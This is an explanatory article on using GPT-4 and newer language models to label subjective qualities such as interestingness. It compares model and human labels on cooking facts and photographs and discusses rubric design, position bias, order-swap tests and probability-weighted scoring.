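# Using GPT-4 to label subjective qualities such as interestingness, and where its labels differ from people's

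## Why people ask a language model what is interesting

Data annotation means labelling material such as sentences, pictures or recordings so that people can count it, sort it or train software on it. An annotator might mark a tweet as relevant to a topic, or a film review as favourable. Since about 2023, the annotator has often been a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in response to instructions.

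Some labels, such as interestingness, describe a person's reaction more than the item itself. Something is interesting to the extent that it catches a person's attention or curiosity. Many published attempts to have a model judge such qualities used GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023. GPT-4 did not clearly succeed. Vedula, Castellucci and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement with Conversational Interfaces*, found that it agreed with people on 44% of cooking facts. The first reason to ask a model anyway is the price of asking people.

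### What human labels cost

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that annotation has traditionally needed trained people who know the subject. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) describes two options researchers had until recently. They could train research assistants, who tend to produce good labels but are expensive. Or they could use a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people do small tasks for small payments, but the labels might not be good enough for complicated tasks.

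Vedula and colleagues had two experts judge 750 cooking facts. For each fact, both experts labelled five features, gave an overall verdict, and picked the feature that mattered most. This took 10,500 judgements, and Vedula and colleagues concede that the method may not scale.

### How a model labels an item

To label an item with a model, the researcher gives it a prompt, which is input text made up of instructions followed by the item. The instructions may contain a rubric (a written list of features and definitions for the annotator to apply) and perhaps a few worked examples. Researchers call a prompt with examples "few-shot" and one without them "zero-shot". The model returns a label, which can be a category, a yes or no, or a number, often with a written reason.

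In a typical prompt, *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) asks GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, to score a text from 0 (very objective) to 100 (very subjective), not to lower the score because the text lacks emotion, and to explain why the score is not higher or lower. In a first trial with several models, the scores differed from the human scores by 1 to 18 points. This was an easy test because it used only texts on which the human annotators had largely agreed.

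When a language model gives both a label and a reason, the reason can shape the label only if it comes first. The model builds its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it.

The labels also depend partly on chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The same prompt can therefore produce "interesting" on one run and "not interesting" on the next. Gilardi and colleagues measured this effect on their own, more factual questions by labeling each text twice at each of two temperatures. The two labels matched 91% of the time at the default temperature of 1 and 97% at 0.2. The researchers also opened a new chat session for every tweet so that earlier labels could not influence later ones.

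### Facts and reactions

Xu and colleagues divide annotation tasks into objective and subjective ones. Objective tasks, such as tagging the objects in a picture or the names in a sentence, rely on features that anyone can verify. Subjective tasks, such as judging the emotion in a student's message, require the annotator to infer something the words don't determine. They report that models come close to human accuracy on objective tasks but are less consistent on subjective ones.

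Interestingness is especially subjective. If one cook finds a fact about baking soda dull and another finds it fascinating, neither is wrong. Researchers usually ask several people and use the majority or average answer as the human reference label, which they compare with the model's label. The task is then to predict how a particular group of people would react, and the right answer can change with the group.

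In papers published from 1949 to 1970, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne linked interest to novelty, complexity and uncertainty. People tend to be most interested in things that are neither too simple nor too complex. Paul Silvia's 2005 account treats interest as the result of an appraisal, a person's quick evaluation of an event. In this account, people become interested when something strikes them as new or complex and they also feel able to understand it. This helps explain why the best level of complexity varies so much from person to person. A chess position that absorbs a club player may make no sense to a beginner.

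If interest depends on what the reader already knows, the text of a fact is not enough for an annotator, human or machine, to decide how interesting it is. A model trained on a large part of the internet has to estimate what would be new to somebody who has seen very little of it.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the main argument for asking a language model what is interesting. People constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing should have learned the pattern. The older alternative, a formula for novelty or diversity, has a poor record. For example, a program rewarded for novelty can produce trivial variations that all count as new. The argument makes it reasonable to try a language model, but it doesn't establish how closely the model's labels will match those of any particular audience.

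### The early results, and what became of them

Gilardi and colleagues made an early and influential case for replacing crowd workers with a language model. They took 6,183 tweets and news articles that trained annotators had labeled, and gave MTurk workers and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo, a predecessor of GPT-4) the same written instructions for labeling them. The questions included whether a text was about content moderation (how social media companies screen users' posts), which topic it covered, and what stance it took on a US internet law.

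The model was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers, judged against the trained annotators' labels. Each label cost less than $0.003, roughly a thirtieth of the MTurk price, so labeling every document in the study once would cost less than $19. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) also describes an experiment in which GPT-4 itself outperformed human annotators on political tweets.

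These results don't transfer easily to interestingness. Gilardi and colleagues computed accuracy only on texts that both trained annotators had labeled the same way. That is sensible for content moderation, because it removes texts with no clear answer, but for interestingness it would remove the items on which people's reactions differ. Two runs of the model also agreed more often than trained annotators (79%) or crowd workers (56%) did, but the runs are not independent opinions and can repeat the same error. Even on the simple question of whether a tweet was relevant, accuracy ranged from 83% on tweets by members of Congress to 59% on a sample from 2023, where the model made errors on tweets about the suspension of particular users.

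Three years on, the original question looks close to settled for political texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models relabel texts from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 165 crowd workers labelled the same texts from the same instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The crowd workers did considerably worse. The models also tended to disagree with one another on the same texts that people disagreed on, which suggests that ambiguous texts or vague instructions often cause the disagreement.

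People and language models have both been less reliable at labelling evaluative language. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports agreement too low for either human or machine labels to serve as reliable training data, and recommends a separate check for every new subjective task. All the human annotators in that study were non-native speakers of English, which may account for some of the disagreement. Still, success at sorting political texts is weak evidence of an ability to judge what will interest a reader.

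### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

GPT-4 was the strongest widely available model when much of this research began. GPT-4o followed in May 2024. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the newer model accepts text, sound, images and video, and it matched GPT-4 Turbo, a version released between the two, on English text at half the price.

Both are obsolete by late 2026, and GPT-4 is no longer available for most purposes. Deccan Chronicle's *GPT-4 to Be Replaced by GPT-4o in ChatGPT, Says OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had scheduled its removal from ChatGPT for 30 April 2025. Researchers mostly use the API, which lets other software send requests to a model, and GPT-4 lasted longer there. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the original March 2023 version shut down on 26 March 2026, and gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the June 2023 version, GPT-4 Turbo and the first GPT-4o. The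 same list includes gpt-3.5-turbo, which Gilardi and colleagues used. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, confirmed that the October shutdown of GPT-4 went ahead.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI's current list shows the two later versions of GPT-4o remaining in the API until 14 January 2027, so in December 2026 researchers have a few weeks left to repeat experiments on them. Repeating an experiment on GPT-4 would require a special arrangement for dedicated capacity, which OpenAI says it can sometimes provide.

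Many comparisons use these models largely because they were available. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3 for their first experiments because it was the best language model available at the time, then switched to GPT-4 for later ones. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of a neighbouring field, found that 25 of 44 studies used GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 and GPT-3 the next most common, and suggests that researchers chose GPT-3.5 because it was the most accessible and the best known. Researchers probably choose models for annotation for the same reasons. Collecting human ratings and publishing the comparison also takes time, so the model is older by the time the results appear.

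### What people do with the labels

One use is filtering data. Gilardi and colleagues' relevance labels, for example, identify the tweets worth studying in a noisy collection of 2.6 million. Relevance is easier to check than interest, but a team could use the same procedure to keep only the interesting items.

Companies also choose content for users. Vedula and colleagues at Amazon wanted a voice assistant to offer a cook an interesting fact in the middle of a recipe. They tested GPT-4 as a substitute for the people who labelled the candidate facts.

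A third use is scoring other models. For example, a language model grades summaries for fluency, and developers use the grades in place of readers' opinions. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that this practice spread faster than the evidence for it. Much of that evidence is correlation with human ratings, which often come from people given vague or inconsistent instructions.

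In the most ambitious use, the label determines what a system tries next. OMNI, a method by Zhang and colleagues, trains an agent (a program that learns by trial and error) in a world with far more tasks than it could ever practise. A standard technique picks tasks by learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate has recently changed. But an agent can keep making progress on pointless variations of a task. OMNI therefore adds a language model, which receives a list of what the agent already does well and predicts which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next.

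The prediction works as a filter. Let $r_i$ be the sampling rate that learning progress gives to task $i$, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the model calls the task interesting and 0.001 if it calls it boring. The probability of practising the task is then

$$P_i = \frac{r_i m_i}{\sum_j r_j m_j}$$

Of two tasks with equal learning progress, the agent practises the boring one a thousand times less often.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 in Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, and with GPT-4 in BabyAI, a grid world with written commands. Crafter had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. A task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. Results are medians over ten runs.

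| How the agent's tasks were picked | Crafter: tasks learned | Crafter: interesting tasks learned | BabyAI: tasks learned, of 1,364 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| Learning progress and the model's labels | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The labels clearly helped the agent, but the result is weaker evidence about human interest because Zhang and colleagues decided in advance which Crafter tasks were boring. Most of the boring tasks repeated another task in a larger quantity, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. The model did almost as well as an oracle that Zhang and colleagues built to supply the correct labels, but spotting a near-duplicate is much easier than predicting what will interest a stranger. The successor system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a model invent new tasks and then compare each one with the most similar tasks already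 in its archive. The model must judge whether the new task is interesting, and the prompt lists "novel, surprising, diverse, worthwhile" as examples of what that could mean.

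## Defining the quality: GPT-4 and the cooking facts

Anyone who wants facts labelled as interesting has to define "interesting". Vedula and colleagues had to do this for their voice assistant. Long tasks such as recipes can tire people, and some give up before the end. The team hoped that a well-chosen fact along the way would keep them going. Their paper appeared in June 2024 in the industry track of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

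### Five features and two experts

Drawing on psychological theories of interest, the team wrote a rubric with five features: conciseness, specificity, novelty, relevance and informativeness. An annotator can judge conciseness and specificity by reading the fact, and relevance by comparing it with the recipe. To judge novelty, the annotator has to decide whether the fact would be new to an average user. Informativeness depends on both the text and the reader, since even a detailed sentence about yeast won't inform a professional baker who already knows what it says.

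The two experts' agreement on the 750 facts roughly follows that order: 0.88 for conciseness, 0.84 for specificity, 0.75 for informativeness and 0.68 for novelty. With only two experts, the ranking may partly reflect their own habits, but it is what one would expect if judgements become less consistent the more they depend on the reader. The experts also named novelty as the feature that decided whether a fact was interesting, even though they agreed on it least.

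Vedula and colleagues then combined the labels into a weighted score, which marked 606 of the 750 facts (81%) as interesting. Different weights would have given a different total. An annotator who called every fact interesting without reading any of them would have matched about 81% of these labels.

### GPT-4's labels for 75 facts

The team had GPT-4 label 75 facts, but its task differed slightly from the experts'. GPT-4 labelled four features, but not conciseness, and the team instructed it in the prompt to judge overall interest "based only on the schema features", meaning the features in the rubric. An expert could still call a fact interesting for a reason outside the rubric.

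The 44% agreement was on overall interest, and little of it remains after correcting for chance. GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than 58% of the time on specificity and relevance, but only 31% of the time on novelty. It also named informativeness as the deciding feature in its verdicts, while people named novelty.

Choosing yes-or-no labels by tossing a coin would match half the human labels on average, whatever those labels are, and with 75 facts the result would typically vary by about six percentage points. GPT-4's 44% is within the range a coin could easily produce. A coin would score as low as GPT-4's 31% on novelty less than once in a thousand attempts, so GPT-4 must have differed from people on novelty in some systematic way.

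It need not have had people's judgements backwards, however. Suppose the experts called 80% of the facts new and GPT-4 called 20% of them new, with no connection between the two sets of choices. Their expected agreement would be

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

or 32%, very close to what Vedula and colleagues found. The 80% and 20% are invented, but they show that a much stricter idea of what counts as new would be enough to produce the result.

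Some indirect evidence suggests that GPT-4 was stricter about overall interest too. If the 75 facts resembled the full set, people found about 61 of them interesting and 14 not. GPT-4 disagreed with people on 42 facts. At most 14 of those could be facts that only GPT-4 found interesting, so at least 28 would be facts that only people found interesting. GPT-4 would then have called at most 47 facts interesting, compared with people's 61.

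This reasoning depends on the 75 facts being typical. It would be unnecessary if Vedula and colleagues had published a table showing how many facts were called interesting by both GPT-4 and people, by only GPT-4, by only people, and by neither. Their appendix lists example facts with the human labels but not GPT-4's, so readers can't examine individual disagreements either.

The test also used only 75 facts, so the 95% confidence interval is 33% to 55% for overall agreement and 21% to 42% for agreement on novelty. Even 58% is not clearly better than a coin flip. All the facts were about cooking and the team reported only one prompt, so the results may not hold for other subjects or prompts.

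### Is subjectivity enough to explain it?

Vedula and colleagues attribute the gap to the subjectivity of interest. Subjectivity surely limits people as well as models, but the experts agreed with each other far more often than GPT-4 agreed with them. The experts gave the same novelty label to at least 68% of the facts, and GPT-4 matched them on less than half that share. The 68% minimum holds whether or not the experts' score of 0.68 is corrected for chance, because a chance-corrected score is never higher than the plain share of matching labels.

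A fair objection is that the two experts had more in common than the written rubric. People who work on the same labelling task may come to share a sense of how generous to be, or of what an ordinary cook knows, so two strangers might have agreed less. In that case, the difficulty would be that the experts followed rules nobody wrote down for GPT-4, which a team can address by writing them down.

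Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave several 2026 models written criteria and compared their judgments with human labels. On all seven datasets with ordered rating levels, including language learners' essays and chatbot conversations, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Most models also gave lower ratings than people did. On the essays, human raters placed 36% of their grades in the top two levels, while none of the five model judges in the main comparison placed more than about 4% there.

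Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that the models' criteria left out. They call this explanation exploratory because they worked it out from the errors afterwards. The models also read rewritten rubrics, while the raters had the original instructions. The explanation doesn't account for why one model, Perplexity's Decider, came close to human raters' accuracy on the essays in one of its modes. Even so, a model that hasn't been told how generously to rate could produce results much like GPT-4's on the cooking facts.

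### Why novelty might have gone worst

Several explanations fit the novelty result in particular. All of them are hypotheses.

The most obvious explanation is that GPT-4 was poor at estimating what other people know. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related skill. They gave more than 20 models exam questions with the correct answers and asked how hard students would find each one. They then compared the models' estimates with difficulty measured in tests on real students, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.28. GPT-4o scored 0.40 and the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34, so a more capable model was not necessarily a better judge of difficulty. On medical licensing questions, which depend most on specialist knowledge, the average was 0.13.

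The errors also leaned in one direction, with stronger models rating the questions as easier than they were for students. Telling a model to act as a weak student did little to stop it answering correctly. Li and colleagues call the underlying problem the curse of knowledge. The same problem could affect the cooking facts, because a model that overestimates what people know will label too few facts as new to them.

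Models do well at some tasks of this kind, though. Brysbaert, Martinez and Reviriego Vasallo (2024), in *Moving beyond word frequency based on tally counting*, found that a model's estimates of how familiar words are correlated strongly with people's ratings. Text contains plenty of evidence of a word's familiarity, because people write familiar words often. It may contain less evidence of how many home cooks have heard a particular fact, because a fact can appear on thousands of web pages that few cooks have opened.

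In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) showed 4,407 everyday statements to 2,046 people and 35 models, and asked whether the respondent agreed with each statement and whether most other people would. The models almost always gave the same answer to both questions, which suggests that a model may not keep its own view separate from its estimate of other people's. Yet one version of GPT-4 scored above the median person on a measure that combined agreeing with the majority and predicting its opinion. Using one's own view to guess other people's works well when the two usually match, but it works badly for novelty if the model has read far more than the people it is guessing about.

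A related explanation is that GPT-4 had already read the facts, or something very like them, during training. Chhibber, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perception of Surprise*, describe a formula that makes the difficulty precise. Let $\pi_0(\theta)$ be what a person believes before reading a fact $X$, expressed as probabilities, and let $\pi(\theta \mid X)$ be what the person believes afterwards. One measure of surprise is the distance between the two,

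$$S(X) = D_{KL}\big(\pi_0(\theta)\,\|\,\pi(\theta \mid X)\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of beliefs are identical. A reader who already knows the fact doesn't change any beliefs, so the surprise is zero. To label novelty for an average user, a model has to use the average user's starting beliefs and ignore what it learned in training.

People's reactions fit this account well. Chhibber and colleagues recruited 106 people on MTurk and asked whether each of a series of facts surprised them and whether they had known it before. Those who already knew a fact were far less likely to be surprised. If the estimate is in log-odds, as is usual for such models, their odds of surprise were about a sixtieth of other people's. One of the facts was that *People* magazine had named Sandra Bullock its "Most Beautiful Woman" of 2015. One participant remembered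 the magazine and was not surprised, while another was surprised because of the actress's age.

Some facts, however, affected most people in much the same way. Of 13 people who ranked facts about human-animal hybrids, 10 said the most surprising was the link to furry fandom, a subculture devoted to animal characters with human traits. A model might therefore do well by learning which facts tend to surprise people, even without information about what any one reader has read.

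GPT-4 may also have judged people's knowledge correctly but used a different cut-off. A yes-or-no label requires a cut-off, and neither "new" nor "interesting" has a fixed one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, show that a model's cut-off can move easily. They asked ten recent models to mark 600 answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answers supplied. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the wording of the prompt rarely affected it. Leniency, the share of a model's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, changed much more. It fell by 28.9 percentage points when the prompt was detailed, and switching models could shift it by up to 56.1 points.

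On that task, a shift in leniency had little effect because few cases were borderline. Cooking facts probably include many more borderline cases. If a third of the facts are mildly new to most people, a stricter cut-off could flip a third of the labels. Results from one prompt and one model can't distinguish that effect from the model misunderstanding what people know.

### Novelty and informativeness

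GPT-4 may have chosen informativeness as the deciding feature for the same reason that its agreement on novelty was low. If it treated few of the facts as new, it could rarely give novelty as the reason a fact was interesting, and informativeness was a natural substitute. The two features also overlap. In the everyday sense, an informative sentence tells a person something they didn't know, but people also call a sentence informative when it contains a lot of detail. GPT-4 may have used the second meaning, which can be judged from the text alone.

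*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) offers some support for the idea that models judge novelty from the surface of a text. The study paired each of 50 research questions that real papers had pursued with a question written by GPT-5.5. Two experts and two other models used the same rubric to judge which question in each pair was less obvious, with ties allowed. The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs, while an expert and a model agreed on only 22% to 40%. According to the experts, many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a research gap but were narrow and stayed close to the papers it had read.

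Here the models were too generous. They preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% and 52% of pairs, while the experts preferred the researchers' question in 78% and 56%. So language models don't always underrate novelty, as GPT-4 did with the cooking facts. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), no model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas on any dimension, and the scores tended to cluster a little above the middle of the scale. Models newer than GPT-4 still have difficulty judging novelty, but whether they overrate or underrate it seems to depend on the material and the question.

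### What a rubric should specify

The cooking rubric doesn't specify how much "an average user" knows, so GPT-4 had to work that out for itself. Stating the comparison more exactly seems to increase agreement. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), three people and a model rated the novelty of research ideas, either in general or against a given set of papers. The average correlation between two people was 0.14 for general novelty and 0.42 for novelty against the papers. The correlation between the model's ratings and the people's average rating rose from 0.50 to 0.68.

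The model's figures look better than the people's partly because an average of three ratings is steadier than a single rating. But both improved when the question became "new compared with these papers". A cooking rubric can't list everything a user has read, but it could describe the user, for example as someone who cooks most evenings, follows recipes and has never studied food science. It could also include a few facts that such a person would know and a few that would be new to them. Borderline examples would be especially useful because they show the model where the cut-off is.

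A rubric should also include a label for each feature. If Vedula and colleagues had asked GPT-4 only whether each fact was interesting, they would have had the 44% figure but little idea of what to fix. The feature labels showed that novelty was a much bigger problem than specificity or relevance.

The overall label is still necessary, because it shows whether the features add up to the verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to check this, called schematic adherence. For each item $i$, a researcher takes the model's feature scores $f_{i1}, \dots, f_{ik}$ and looks for the weights that best reproduce its overall verdict $o_i$:

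$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

The weights $\beta_j$ measure how much each feature contributes, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part the features don't explain. A more flexible version also allows features to interact. The share of variation explained by the better of the two versions ranged across models from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. At 0.10, the model's verdicts depend almost entirely on something other than its own feature scores.

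This check would be particularly useful for the cooking facts. GPT-4's explanation gave informativeness as the deciding feature, but a model's explanation may not match what its labels depend on. Fitting the equation to GPT-4's labels would show whether informativeness had the most weight, and fitting it to the experts' labels would show whether novelty did. If the two sets of weights were similar, the disagreement would come mostly from what GPT-4 and the experts each counted as new, and the definition of novelty would be the first thing to rewrite.

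## Putting the question: yes or no, a score, or a choice between two

Even with a good rubric, the labels depend on whether the model must answer yes or no, give a score, or choose the more interesting of two items. Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, asked people and GPT-4o about the same photographs in two of these ways. The model seemed to agree with people almost perfectly on yes-or-no questions, but it agreed about two thirds of the time when choosing between two photographs.

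### Yes or no

Abdullahu and Grabner selected 1,000 everyday pictures from Flickr, spread evenly across the range of an earlier score for how widely each picture appeals. Five MTurk workers answered "Is this image interesting to you?" for each picture and gave a short reason. GPT-4o answered nearly the same question five times per picture. The majority answer became the label, and four matching answers out of five counted as a consensus.

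People reached a consensus on 91.9% of the pictures, and the consensus was yes for 99.9% of those. GPT-4o gave consistent answers on 93.9% of the pictures and answered yes for 95.3% of those. Its label matched the human label on 92.9% of all the pictures.

GPT-4o matched people on 93.6% of the pictures where they had a consensus, far above the 44% for cooking facts. We can learn almost nothing about its judgement from this figure, because a program that always answered yes would have matched them on 99.9%. Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, matched them on 98.3%, but 99.8% of its consistent answers were yes, so choosing a model by this figure would favour the one that answers no least often.

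Abdullahu and Grabner suggest that people and models look for something interesting when asked to find it, and then make up a story to support the answer. Most photographs contain something that could count as interesting. The workers were also paid one cent per picture, which probably gave them little reason to be selective.

A yes-or-no question works only if both answers come up reasonably often. A researcher can check this on a few dozen items before paying to label the rest. If nearly every answer is yes, a stricter question might help, such as whether someone would stop scrolling to look at the picture.

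### A choice between two

Raters in a pairwise comparison must choose one of two items, so they can't call everything interesting. Abdullahu and Grabner put each picture into five random pairs, 2,500 in total, and asked five workers per pair which image was more interesting to them. GPT-4o again answered five times.

People now reached a consensus, with at least four of five agreeing, on only 56.3% of the pairs. Random choices would produce a consensus on 37.5%, so the workers' tastes overlapped only somewhat. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 66.2% of all pairs, on 73.8% of those where people had a consensus, and on 56.5% of those where they split three to two. We would expect this gap if the model had learned something about common taste, because a three-to-two majority could easily have gone the other way with five different people.

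GPT-4o did better than the older methods in the same study. On the consensus pairs, a model trained to predict which pictures have wide appeal matched people 69.6% of the time. Choosing the picture with more comments on Flickr matched them 68.0% of the time, about six percentage points less than GPT-4o.

GPT-4o was also much more consistent than people. It gave the same answer in at least four of its five runs on 95.5% of pairs, compared with 56.3% for people. But its five answers, like Gilardi and colleagues' repeated runs, are not independent opinions. A model could also be perfectly consistent for the wrong reason, such as always choosing the second picture.

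### The order-swap test

GPT-4o did choose the second picture far too often. This is an example of position bias, a tendency to choose an item because of where it appears in the prompt. The test for it has three steps:

1. Show the model picture A followed by picture B, and record which picture it chooses.
2. In a new session, show B followed by A with the same wording.
3. Compare the pictures it chose. If the model chose A both times, its answer changed from "first" to "second", as it should. If it answered "second" both times, it chose B and then A, and the order decided the result.

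In 36% of the pairs, GPT-4o chose whichever picture was second. Abdullahu and Grabner dropped those pairs and kept the other 1,599 (64%) for later analyses, so the 66.2% agreement presumably covers only the pairs they kept.

It is possible to estimate what agreement would have been without this filter. In a dropped pair, the second picture is the one people preferred in one order and the other one when the order is reversed. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4o is right exactly half the time. Over all 2,500 pairs, agreement would be

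$$0.64 \times 66.2\% + 0.36 \times 50\% \approx 60\%$$

If GPT-4o saw each pair only once, in random order, its agreement with people would probably be about 60% rather than 66%. Abdullahu and Grabner report that the order errors had little to do with whether people agreed with each other. If the errors were equally common among the consensus pairs, agreement on those pairs would fall from 73.8% to about 65%.

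Dropping pairs where the model's answer depended on order is reasonable for collecting training data when there are plenty of pairs to spare. It is less reasonable for measuring how well the model judges, because it removes the pairs the model couldn't judge. A researcher can instead count them as ties. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, kept every pair and averaged the model's probabilities over different orders. Whatever the method, researchers should report the share of answers that depended on order alongside the agreement figure.

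Newer models still have the problem. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare chatbot answers that differed mainly in where an advertisement appeared, with ties allowed. On average, 31.4% of the models' judgments changed when the order was reversed, and even the most consistent model changed 24.4% of its own. Some of these changes may not be position bias, since the count includes changes from a tie to a preference, and a model can also change its judgment by chance. Running the same order twice would show how often judgments change by chance.

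The size of the bias also depends on the task. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it for 21 models on pairs of chatbot answers, using

$$\text{position bias} = \left|P(\text{first item wins}) - 0.5\right|$$

where each pair appears in both orders. A score of 0 means no overall preference for either position, and 0.5 means the model always chooses the same one. GPT-4o scored 0.045, the newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004. Abdullahu and Grabner's results imply about 0.18 for GPT-4o on photographs, because it chose the first picture in half of the showings of the kept pairs and in none of the showings of the dropped ones, or 32% overall. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, but a team labelling pictures would have been badly misled by the figure for text.

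A model can also score low on this measure even if it favours the first item in some pairs and the second in others, because the two errors cancel out. Norman and colleagues therefore also report how often the verdict changes when the two items are swapped. For the median model, the rate was 9% on general chatbot questions and 17% on a harder set with objectively correct answers. For GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o, it rose from 13% to 38%.

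Repeating the question doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, gave the most repeatable answers of the models that Norman and colleagues tested, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the largest position bias, at 0.192.

A researcher also cannot assume which position a model will favour. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose the second item in 91% of the cases where order clearly decided the answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small bias of 0.041 on Norman and colleagues' chatbot answers, but on the summaries in *BayesJudge* it chose the second item in 794 of the 795 cases where order clearly decided the answer.

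Position bias tends to be strongest when the two items are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey. This is a problem for judging interestingness, where many pairs are close.

Another check is to show the model two identical items and allow a tie, since any other answer reveals a preference for a position. A model can pass this check and still be affected by order when the items differ, so the swap test has to use the real items. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), the models always declared a tie when the two texts were identical, but order affected their answers when only one text contained something that looked like a citation.

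### Where GPT-4o and people chose differently

Abdullahu and Grabner had GPT-4o describe each picture, then grouped similar descriptions to see which kinds of picture caused disagreement. People and GPT-4o agreed most on pictures of trains and railways (94%). They agreed on 82% of a group of pictures of birds and flowers, and found nearly all of those interesting. Agreement was lowest in two groups of stage performances, at 47% and 40%. The performers were higher in the ranking built from GPT-4o's pairwise choices than in the one built from people's.

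The reasons GPT-4o gave for its choices also suggest that it may have been judging partly how striking a picture was, which is related to interest but not the same thing. It praised some groups of pictures for their vibrant colours or action and found them interesting, but people did not. On the consensus pairs, GPT-4o's choices matched those of an automatic beauty score 75.1% of the time, slightly more often than they matched people's.

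Such disagreements can be hard to interpret. In one pair, all five workers preferred a bird to a metal sculpture of an insect, while GPT-4o chose the insect all five times and praised its craftsmanship. Abdullahu and Grabner suggest that the workers may not have noticed it was a sculpture, which is plausible given that they were paid a cent per answer. If so, they might have agreed with GPT-4o after a closer look.

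GPT-4o's choices of the more interesting picture may also reflect the tastes of a particular kind of person. Abdullahu and Grabner tried to change these choices by telling GPT-4o that it was a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, aged 25 to 34 or 45 to 54. They ran all eight combinations on 500 pairs and removed those with order errors, which left 116. For each of these pairs, GPT-4o chose the same picture under all eight descriptions.

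This result is less conclusive than it looks, because only 23% of the pairs passed the filter, compared with 64% in the main experiment, and those pairs were probably the ones with the clearest winner. A persona might have changed the choice on the closer pairs that the filter removed. The instruction did affect choices between stereotyped pictures. GPT-4o chose a blue car as more interesting when told to answer as a man, and a pink flower when told to answer as a woman. But for ordinary photographs, the experiment does not support using a one-line persona to represent a particular audience.

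### A score

A pairwise comparison shows which of two items is more interesting but not by how much. Comparing every pair also takes many more questions. A set of 1,000 pictures contains 499,500 pairs, so researchers have to sample them. Scoring takes only one question per item and can, in principle, separate a mildly interesting fact from a fascinating one.

Models use only part of the scale. When Licht and colleagues asked several models to score political texts from 1 to 9 on qualities such as how negative a campaign advertisement was, the scores bunched on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8, although human comparisons showed no such gap. Training data may be part of the cause, since some numbers are much more common in text than others. In one large training dataset, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent".

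Choosing between pairs gave better measurements than these plain scores. But Licht and colleagues found that a simple change to the scoring removed the advantage. Instead of taking the model's most likely score, they averaged all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it:

$$s = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,P(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{9} P(k)}$$

Suppose a model gives one text a 60% chance of a 6, 30% of a 7 and 10% of an 8, and gives another a 90% chance of a 6 and 10% of a 5. Taking the most likely score gives both texts a 6. Averaging the scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives 6.5 for the first and 5.9 for the second.

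With five worked examples in the prompt, weighted scores did as well as pairwise choices or better. For the largest Qwen 2.5 model, the rank correlation with human judgements of political grandstanding was 0.66 with weighted scores and 0.56 with pairwise choices. For negative advertisements, it was 0.92 and 0.87. People are usually more reliable when they compare two items than when they rate one, but these models weren't.

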